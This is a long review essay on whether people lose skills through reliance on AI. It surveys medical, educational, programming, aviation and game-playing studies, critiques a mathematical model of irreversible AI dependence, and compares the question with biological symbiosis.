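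People may do badly without AI for two reasons. Experienced workers may have lost a skill, which is called deskilling, and beginners may never have learned the skill because AI did the work from the start. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle simple to treat, because people only need to resume the practice that AI displaced. People who never learned the skill need someone to teach them.

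### Doctors working without AI again

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others.

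The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

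AI may not have caused the fall. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even when they used the software. That is also below the earlier 28.4%, so something else may have changed, though the difference could be chance. The doctors were busier because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busy doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

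Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the patients who went without AI in the second period were chosen at random. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the further objection that the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination, or fewer advanced ones, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If the software did make them worse, it more likely affected their attention. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI's help become less motivated and less focused without it. Attention might return faster than a forgotten skill, but the follow-up was too short to tell.

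A Norwegian trial gave doctors more time to readjust. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through three phases. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI, 100 with it and 100 after giving it up. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more:

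| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they kept little of the gain. After adjustment for differences between patients, their odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher in the last phase than in the first.

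For the experienced doctors, the odds of detection were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. Their true detection rate after AI could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so the trial may have missed a modest loss. The Polish study's estimate, a 31% fall in the odds, is outside the confidence interval. The trial also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

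*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Some clinicians also report losing skill. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer said their manual planning had become less sharp since AI took over much of it. One compared the skill to a muscle that shrinks from lack of use. These reports deserve attention, but people often misjudge their own skill.

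### Students and programmers who skip the learning

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because researchers can assign beginners at random to work with or without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without any help.

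Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A third group had the same model set up as a tutor, with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. On the practice problems, students without AI scored 28%, those with the ordinary chatbot 42% and those with the tutor 65%. In the exam, students who had practised without AI and those who had used the tutor both scored about 32%, while those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 27%.

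The ordinary chatbot therefore lowered students' exam marks by about a sixth, and they did not notice that they had learned less. Bastani and colleagues think the main problem was that students relied on the chatbot instead of solving the problems themselves, rather than that it gave the right answer only about half the time. The students' most common message asked for the answer. If this explanation is right, a more accurate chatbot could be just as harmful. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the gap lasted.

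Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%.

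The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The two groups' scores differed most on the test questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted the programmers by how they had used the assistant:

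| How they used AI | Programmers | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

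The programmers who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those without AI. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

AI can also affect how hard people try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and access to GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. People who lost the AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

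That comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI could help weak solvers meet that threshold. When they screened people beforehand in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Performance again varied with how people had used the AI. Those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance after people lost access to the AI.

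Other experiments found less harm or none. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse without it, and those with less education kept a modest part of what they had gained. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had asked AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. However, people who needed help may have been weaker to begin with.

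These beginners had gained less from their practice than they could have, but they had mostly not lost a skill. A short lesson might make up the difference. The harm would be greater if someone trained this way for years and then had to work alone or check an AI's work.

### Does the skill come back?

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they had no time to recover. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews several of the experiments, concludes that they do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. It also describes a study by Rani and co-workers, lasting several weeks, in which people were more accurate with AI. Their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items right after using AI declined over the weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI,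 so boredom could explain the decline just as well as AI use.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. About half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the others for one day, while software blocked more than 30 assistants. Giving up AI for longer didn't significantly change how much time people spent working, but it made them less lonely. Some began asking friends or colleagues the questions they would have asked AI.

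Two weeks after the experiment ended, the people who had gone without AI for longer also felt more competent than the others, though not at the end of the 14 days. But people can feel more competent without being so, and they can work the same hours and get less done. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most dependent on it probably didn't sign up.

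The Norwegian trial comes closest to a test of recovery, since its last phase came on average four to six months after the phase with AI. But the doctors had no clear loss to recover from. A better test would start with people whose skill has measurably fallen, have them work without AI for several months, and compare them repeatedly with colleagues who never used it. Without such a test, a bad first day without AI could mean either that people have lost a skill or that they are out of practice. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) nevertheless uses the Polish and Turkish results to fit a model in which such losses can become practically permanent.

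Surveys cannot settle whether using AI weakens critical thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which calls the research "nascent", cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI rated themselves lower on critical thinking habits. AI may have weakened those habits, or people with weaker habits may use AI more.

### Pilots and the practice they must do

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, and the autopilot does nearly all the flying on a typical trip. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes aviation as the best-established example of how automation affects skill. It cites a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots had largely kept their manual skills but that some of their cognitive skills had weakened.

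Casner's team put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks. The researchers had not tested these pilots years earlier, so they could not measure how much each pilot's skills had declined.

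A crew needs these cognitive skills when automation fails. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misunderstood what was happening and stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Regulators have responded by requiring or encouraging practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. US airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days or requalify. Since 2019, they have also had to train in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings and to recover from a full stall. Bastani and colleagues cite the agency's advice as a precedent for other work that people hand over to machines.

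The rules are meant to preserve more than the skill of flying by hand, which seems to last fairly well without practice. Pilots who fly by hand or deal with a simulated failure also have to keep track of the aircraft and decide what to do. To get the same benefit from days without AI, a hospital would need its doctors to make diagnoses on those days, not just carry out procedures.

### Why Go and chess players kept practising

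Machines surpassed the best human players of chess and Go, but people kept learning both games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. Chess.com, a website where people play each other, had more than 100 million registered members by the end of 2022.

Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman Go programs appeared, according to Minkyu Shin and co-workers (2023), who used one such program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. Because a program rated the moves, players who had memorised the moves such programs play would have scored well, so some of the improvement may be imitation. But players still had to choose their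 moves in matches without help.

Professional players have a strong reason to keep learning. Tournaments forbid AI assistance, so a player who relied on it in training and learned nothing would lose. Spectators also want to watch people compete, even though machines play better. But employers that need a working program or a translated contract seldom care whether a person produced it.

Not everyone stayed motivated. When the Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, one reason he gave was that AI had become unbeatable.

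### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Tournament players prepare to play without AI, but a workplace can lose it without warning. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there until late April. ChatGPT stayed available in other European countries, so the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere.

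Their first analysis, which appeared within weeks, covered more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Interest in tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so some people probably recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by learning to work without it.

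The result changed when they revised the study in 2024 with data on more than 36,000 users. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises the revision as finding that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' code. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code during the ban. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes this to suggest that ChatGPT may have been holding them back. Experienced programmers, however, got less done on routine tasks.

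The larger study deserves more weight, so the early figure of a 50% fall is a poor guide to the ban's effect. The ban shows that programmers coped easily with losing a tool they had only just begun to use. It is a weak test of dependence today because ChatGPT had existed for only four months, other coding assistants still worked in Italy, and GitHub activity captures only part of a programmer's work.

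### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI and others without. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that they took about 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Nearly all of them followed the rules, and METR found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Later, some programmers would not give up AI even for pay.

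In February 2026, METR reported that when it repeated the experiment with newer tools, it struggled to recruit programmers because more of them refused to do part of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It concluded that the experiment was missing many of the people and tasks that benefited most from AI, and decided to change the design.

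In Shen and Tamkin's first two trial runs, between 25% and 35% of programmers used AI after being told not to. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

Refusing to work without AI does not prove that someone is unable to. People who drive to work every day may object to walking but still be capable of it. But reluctance can turn into inability, because people who never work without AI get no practice at it. Reluctance also makes the extent of the problem harder for researchers to measure, since the people most dependent on AI are the least likely to volunteer for a study that takes it away.

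### When a supplier withdraws its models

Users sometimes lose access to AI without choosing to. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026).

During those 19 days, people could still use other companies' models, so the withdrawal tested how well they could switch suppliers, as some cicadas did, rather than how well they could work without AI. Counting the customers who moved elsewhere would show how easy it is to leave one company. Measuring the effect on work would require comparing what the same teams finished before, during and after the withdrawal, alongside teams that had never used the two models.

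If no substitute were available, an organisation would need staff who could still do the work. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that managers often expect human abilities to return on their own once a system is gone. Skilled people may have left and taken unwritten knowledge with them, and those who remain may no longer trust their own judgment. The paper cites a 2018 case study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and co-workers of a firm that stopped using accounting software and found that its staff had lost some of the skill the software had replaced.

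Whether people can return to working without AI also depends on who still has the skill. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill. A population whose experts don't use AI can return completely to unaided work, while one whose experts do use it can end up with everyone using AI. An average test score could therefore falsely reassure an organisation whose best people all rely on AI. The model has not yet been tested against data from real workplaces, but it suggests that training those who go back to working without AI would make a wider return easier.

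### Who trains the next experts?

Experts retire, so an organisation also needs beginners who learn the work. Employers have less reason to hire beginners if AI can do the simple tasks they used to learn on. If employers cut back on hiring beginners before AI could do the whole job, that would be an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment.

There are some signs in the United States that AI is reducing employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined records from a large payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The comparison accounts for problems that affected a whole company, but it cannot rule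 out every other cause, such as a change in how technology firms recruit after a hiring boom.

Using Danish records, by contrast, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations. Their data ended in 2024, so they would have missed any later change. Neither study measured training directly. A company can hire fewer beginners yet teach them well, or hire as many as before and let AI do the work they should be learning from.

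When a profession stops training beginners, it takes years for a shortage of experts to appear. Suppose a profession trains nobody for ten years and then starts again. At first the work goes on as usual, because the experienced staff are still there. Ten years after training resumes, nobody in the profession has between 10 and 20 years of experience, and many of the older experts who could have taught the newcomers have retired.

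## A mathematical model of irreversible dependence on AI

No experiment has yet followed people long enough to show whether a skill lost to AI comes back, but a mathematical model can show what certain assumptions would lead to over a longer period. In March 2026, Park and colleagues released a model inspired by *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and whose genome shrank as its host supplied more of what it needed. They conclude that human capability collapses once AI becomes good enough, and that the collapse is practically irreversible.

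The model describes how people come to need AI and leaves out institutions that stop needing people. In its equations, people can become trapped in dependence, but only while they keep choosing AI. If they stopped, then under the same equations they would regain their skills far sooner than the paper claims.

### The two equations

The model follows human capability, H, and delegation, D, which is the share of tasks that people hand over to AI. Both run from 0 to 1, and they change over time according to

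dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| H | Human capability (1 is full competence) | Starts near 0.8 |
| D | Share of tasks delegated to AI | Starts near 0.1 |
| D̄ | Average delegation across the population | Starts near 0.1 |
| K | AI capability | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| α | Learning rate | 0.05 |
| β | Forgetting rate | 0.03 |
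| ε | Residual ability to relearn from nothing | 0.01 |
| γ | How strongly people respond to AI's advantage | 0.5 |
| δ | Strength of social pressure | 0.5 |

The first half of the first equation describes learning. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves. They learn faster if they already have some skill, then slow down as they approach full competence. The second half describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too.

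When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. In one, people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), and in the other, they have no capability and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). A dividing line separates the starting points that lead to independence from those that lead to dependence, so two populations that start almost alike can end up at opposite extremes. When K is above 1, only the dependent state is stable.

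Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analysed a similar model and found that the two states arise only when people adjust how much they delegate according to results. When AI does better than they do, they delegate more, practise less and fall further behind it. If they always delegate the same share of their tasks, skill settles at a single level, as it does in the first equation above when D is constant.

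### What the simulations found

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps. At each step, a person either practised or delegated, and their skill also varied slightly at random. AI failed 5% of the time, which forced everyone to practise. The researchers ran this 50 times for each level of AI capability:

| AI capability (K) | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
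| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Capability fell most steeply near K = 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. This threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when the other settings changed.

They also simulated rules that make people do some tasks without AI. At K = 0.90, human capability ended at 0.159 with no rule, 0.218 if people had to do 10% of tasks without AI, 0.305 at 20% and 0.528 at 40%. Unreliable AI had a similar effect, with capability ending at 0.127 if AI never failed and 0.346 if it failed a quarter of the time.

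The 20% rule nearly doubles the final level, but people would still lose more than 60% of the capability they started with. The first equation alone is even less encouraging. If people delegate a constant share of their work, capability settles at about

1 − βD / (α(1 − D))

or close to zero if this is negative. With the simulations' values, it turns negative once people delegate more than 62.5% of their tasks. Someone who delegated 80% would end with a capability of about 0.007, not 0.305.

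The simulated benefit must therefore depend partly on something else. Some of the simulated people may not have delegated everything the rule allowed. The simulations also use scope, the share of professional cognitive tasks that AI can do, which Park and colleagues set at 0.7. Scope appears in neither equation, so the equations alone are not enough to reproduce these results.

### How long would recovery take?

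Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their first equation is simple enough to check this by hand. If people stop using AI, D is 0 and the forgetting term disappears:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

This rate of change is positive whenever capability, H, is below 1, so capability rises from any starting point below 1. The dividing line between the two stable states exists only while people can choose to delegate. The paper claims that capability below a certain point stays low even after AI is gone, but this does not follow from its equation.

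Integrating the equation gives the time that capability takes to rise from 0 to 0.5:

T = ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) / (α(1 + ε))

For ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6/α. The paper instead gives a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α, which is more than 20 times as long. A full recovery would take that long if people kept learning as slowly as they do at the start, but in the model learning speeds up as skill returns.

At the simulations' learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives 92 steps, but the paper's supplement gives about 2,000. A separate analysis in the same paper gives 77.8 steps, almost exactly what the equation predicts if people start at a capability of 0.01 instead of zero.

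The supplement also proves that zero capability is permanent if people have no residual ability to relearn (ε = 0). The proof is correct, but a population that starts with any skill approaches zero without ever reaching it, because in that version of the equation any loss of capability is proportional to what remains.

The paper compares the loss of skill to Muller's ratchet, the build-up of harmful mutations in populations that do not exchange genes. But in this equation even 1% of a skill is enough to regrow the rest, while a bacterium that has lost every working copy of a gene has nothing to rebuild it from.

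The equations support a different kind of lock-in. While AI is available and does the work better, people who have lost a skill have little reason to practise it, and those who make a small effort soon go back to delegating. To regain the skill, they would have to practise enough to cross the dividing line, or adopt a rule that kept them practising. Whether they could depends on how much output they would lose while practising, which the model does not include.

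### What the fitted learning rate means

The length of 4.6/α in years depends on the learning rate, α. Park and colleagues estimated α from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Fitting the first equation to maths scores from 15 countries, they obtained α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. On their scale, the OECD average of 500 points in 2003 corresponds to a capability of 0.64.

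If 0.013 is a yearly rate, people who gave up AI would need about 350 years to get from nothing to a capability of 0.5. Yet the average 15-year-old reaches 0.64 after about ten years of school, having started with almost no maths. For the equation to allow that, α would have to be about 0.5 a year, some 40 times the fitted value:

| Source of the learning rate | α | Time from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
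| Simulations | 0.05 per step | 92 steps |
| School scores, best estimate | 0.013 per year | About 350 years |
| School scores, top of the 95% confidence interval | 0.038 per year | About 120 years |
| Children who reach 0.64 in ten years | About 0.5 per year | About 9 years |

Direct measurements of learning also contradict the fitted rate. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students around age 15 gain about 20 points in a year. The fitted equation allows at most 2.6 points, even if students never delegate anything. Among the ten places in the OECD's latest estimates, Serbia has the slowest maths gain, at 7.4 points a year, which is nearly three times that maximum.

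Younger children can learn faster still. NWEA's *MAP Growth 2025 norms quick reference* gives typical test scores for US schools. The average reading score rises from 138 at the start of kindergarten to 182 at the end of second grade and peaks at 218 in high school, so children make more than half of the total gain in their first three school years. A score of 138 does not mean zero skill, so the comparison with the model is only rough.

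The fitted α evidently does not measure how fast people learn. PISA tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so the fit describes how the average score changes from one group to the next, which depends on slow changes in schools and society. The fitted β has the same problem as a measure of forgetting, since later students may score lower because they learned less.

Even if the fitted rates are accurate, recovering from a decade of complete delegation would take about eight years without AI, not centuries. Capability would fall from 0.64 to about 0.615 over that decade.

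A society could still take longer to recover a skill than a child takes to learn it, because children need teachers. The model cannot show how much longer, since it has no separate measure of who could teach. An average capability of 0.05 could mean that everyone remembers a little, or that one person in 20 is fully competent and could start teaching others immediately.

### Do the school scores support the model?

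Park and colleagues report that their equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 national test scores from 2003 to 2022. They had no measure of how much maths students delegated to machines, so they used the share of people with internet access. That share reached 97% in Sweden, but students there did not delegate 97% of their maths. All the tests took place before AI chatbots were in wide use.

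The timing does not fit well either. Internet access spread throughout the period, but the OECD reports that average maths scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then fell sharply. Newer scores, which were not used to fit the equation, allow a rough test of it. With internet access at 90%, the equation predicts a fall of about four points between 2022 and 2025, but the actual fall across 35 OECD countries was nine points.

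Türkiye, one of the 15 countries in the fit, is a clearer problem for the model. Its maths scores rose at a rate of 35 points per decade between 2015 and 2025. The fitted equation allows a rise of at most 26 points per decade, even in a country with no internet.

The model also looks simpler than it is. Park and colleagues compare it with two rivals using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with every number the researchers had to estimate. A lower score is better. Their equation scores 521 with three estimated numbers, a model of exponential decline scores 547 with 16, and a separate straight line for each country scores 541 with 30. But their equation, like the rival models, also needs a starting capability for each of the 15 countries, and Park and colleagues leave these out of its count. Including them would add about 69 points to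 its score and make it the worst of the three.

The 94.6% figure is less impressive for the same reason. Much of the variation is probably between countries whose scores stay high and countries whose scores stay low, and a model that starts from each country's own level captures that difference without explaining any change in scores.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that these data cannot establish what caused the decline. The OECD found no single explanation for the fall in reading scores, which tend to move with maths scores. It points to shorter attention spans, more classroom disruption, more missed school, the after-effects of the pandemic and heavier use of digital devices.

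PISA now includes questions about students' use of AI, which give a better measure of delegation than internet access does. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46% of students in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who use AI for particular schoolwork tasks, such as summarising or drafting texts, score about 20 points lower in science than those who do not. Students who use AI weekly for general purposes do about as well as non-users.

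The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never use AI to draft assignments averaged 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who do so daily or almost daily, after adjustment for social and economic background. Delegating schoolwork to AI may reduce learning, but students who find science hard may also be more likely to delegate it. Testing the same students at several ages would help separate these explanations.

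### Forgetting rates from single results

For other skills, Park and colleagues estimated forgetting from published studies with the formula

β = −ln(1 − decline) / t

where t is how long people had used the technology. The Turkish students' 17% lower exam marks after four sessions give 0.047 per session. The Polish doctors' 21% lower detection rate after 12 weeks gives 0.02 per week. With one result and one unknown number in each case, the formula always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for the model. The authors acknowledge this.

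Several of the results do not measure lost skill. The Turkish students had learned less than their classmates, which is different from forgetting. In a simulator, 38% of airline pilots failed certain tasks, and the paper treats this as a 38% loss of capability. But a failure rate also depends on where the pass mark is. If many pilots were only just good enough to begin with, a small decline could make 38% of them fail.

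The estimate for satellite navigation has a similar weakness. The paper converts a correlation of −0.68 between people's GPS use and the change in their spatial memory over three years into a loss of about 30%. But a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, not how large the change was. The correlation could be the same whether people's memory declined by an average of 3% or 30%.

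The paper also cites the Turkish experiment as early support for its predictions about recovery, because students who used the tutoring version of the chatbot did as well as those without AI. But these students had not lost any skill, so the experiment did not test recovery.

### Why the threshold is near 0.85

The threshold comes from the simulations. In the equations, full independence remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which can push people across the dividing line before capability reaches that level.

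The starting point may matter more. At K = 0.85, with the simulations' other settings but without scope or AI failures, the two equations balance at a capability of 0.94 and a delegation of 0.09. The simulated people start with a capability of 0.8 and a delegation of 0.1, which puts them on the dependent side of the line, so they would become dependent even without random variation. In the paper's supplement, people who start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate only 2% of tasks keep nearly all their capability for every K below 1. A population's current skill and habits could therefore move the threshold considerably.

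To apply the threshold to real AI, Park and colleagues divide a model's score on each of four professional tests by a human expert's score, and count any ratio above 1 as 1. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83, just below the threshold.

GPT-4.1 already had the maximum score of 1 on two of the four tests, and this cap makes it impossible to tell whether AI has only matched human experts or far surpassed them. The difference matters because, in the equations, AI that is better than any human makes full dependence inevitable, whatever people's skill at the start. But chess and Go programs surpassed the best humans years ago, and people kept practising both games because the rules of competition gave them a reason to. The second equation does not include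 such rules, or any motive other than AI's advantage and the behaviour of others.

The model also leaves out learning from AI. When Huang and Vishnoi added such learning to their own model, the dependent state remained, but people in that state kept some skill. If people learn from AI's work as strongly as they forget through disuse, they end up with half of the AI's skill instead of none. They would still have to study what the AI produces, and people who only want the answer may not.

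Other models have produced a similar collapse. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), human capability falls to zero once people use AI intensively enough. That threshold also follows from the equation chosen for how capability grows. Agreement between these models is weak evidence for such a collapse, because they share the assumption that people with little skill learn slowly and lose skill when they delegate.

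Park and colleagues write that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold or the existence of two stable states. They call the threshold, their main result, "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". The problems with the single results and the school scores suggest that even the forgetting rates are uncertain.

### What would test the model

To test for the threshold, researchers could randomly assign people doing the same work to AI systems of different ability and follow them for months or years. If the model is right, people's unaided skill should be nearly the same across the weaker systems and then drop abruptly at some level of AI ability. A gradual decline as AI ability increases would count against the model.

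Researchers would need to record what share of tasks people actually delegate and choose at random which tasks people do alone. Huang and Vishnoi point out that people who choose for themselves might keep the easy tasks and delegate the hard ones, so their results may not represent their real skill. The two authors also list findings that would count against such a model, including that early reliance on AI makes no difference to later skill among people who started out equally good, and that more capable AI does not change how much people can safely rely on it early on.

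If people who have lost a skill stop using AI, the equation predicts that they will improve slowly at first and then faster. Starting with a tenth as much skill should add only about 2.3/α to the recovery time, so people who have lost nearly all of the skill should not take vastly longer than people who have lost most of it. If they do, the loss is harder to reverse than the equation implies. Researchers should test recovery both with and without experienced teachers, since a society that has lost its experts would have to relearn the skill without them.

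## What separates the locked-in cases from the reversible ones

Park and colleagues' model leaves out several things that could decide whether people recover a skill, including whether anyone is left to teach it. Another way to look for what makes dependence reversible is to compare cases in which it ended and cases in which it did not. The broadest data come from experiments in which biologists removed bacteria from their hosts.

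### What hosts lose without their bacteria

Fisher and colleagues collected 378 measurements from 84 studies, covering 106 partnerships between bacteria and insects, plants, fungi, worms and other hosts. Some studies had counted offspring, while others had measured survival or body size. The researchers put all the results on one scale:

dependence = 100 × (W(with) − W(without)) / W(with)

W is the host's fitness with or without the symbiont. A host that has 50 offspring with its bacteria and 20 without them scores 60%. The averages differed widely between kinds of partnership:

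| Kind of symbiont | Average drop in host fitness after removal |
|---|---|
| Inherited from a parent | 52% |
| Acquired afresh in each generation | 21% |
| Supplies nutrients | 43% |
| Defends against enemies | 28% |
| Supplies nutrients and is inherited | 61% |
| Supplies nutrients and is acquired afresh | 19% |

An inherited symbiont is present in every generation, so the host can adapt to it. A host also needs nutrients all the time but protection only when an enemy attacks.

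In the 54 cases with known dates, older partnerships were not significantly more dependent. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out some effect of age, but Jeon's amoebae became completely dependent within a few years. AI's newness is therefore no reason to expect people's dependence on it to stay mild.

These averages have exceptions. A giant deep-sea tubeworm acquires its bacteria from its surroundings and cannot live without them, while aphids inherit the defensive bacterium *Regiella* but do about as well after losing it. The difference is also less certain than the averages suggest. After allowing for kinship among the bacteria, the researchers estimated that removing inherited symbionts reduced host fitness by about 37 percentage points more than removing acquired ones, with a 95% credible interval from 8 points less to 68 points more. When they used only offspring counts and allowed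 for kinship among the hosts, the interval was 12 to 87 points more. The comparison by function plotted only seven defensive partnerships, and those results depend on how many enemies the experimenters introduced.

The data are correlational, so they do not show that inheritance causes dependence. Dependence could also favor inheritance, since hosts that already rely heavily on a symbiont would benefit from passing it on reliably.

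Fisher and colleagues measured dependence, not whether it could be reversed. Pauli and colleagues studied two strains of *E. coli* that would both score 100% on this measure, since neither could make an amino acid it needed, but only one regained its independence.

### Who goes back to living alone

In *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence*, Chomicki, Kiers and Renner (2020) review the evidence for three predictions and find support for each: less dependent partners return to living alone more often, the benefits of obligate partnerships vary less with the surroundings, and partnerships with different levels of dependence have different safeguards against cheating. But they stress that species have taken many different routes into and out of dependence.

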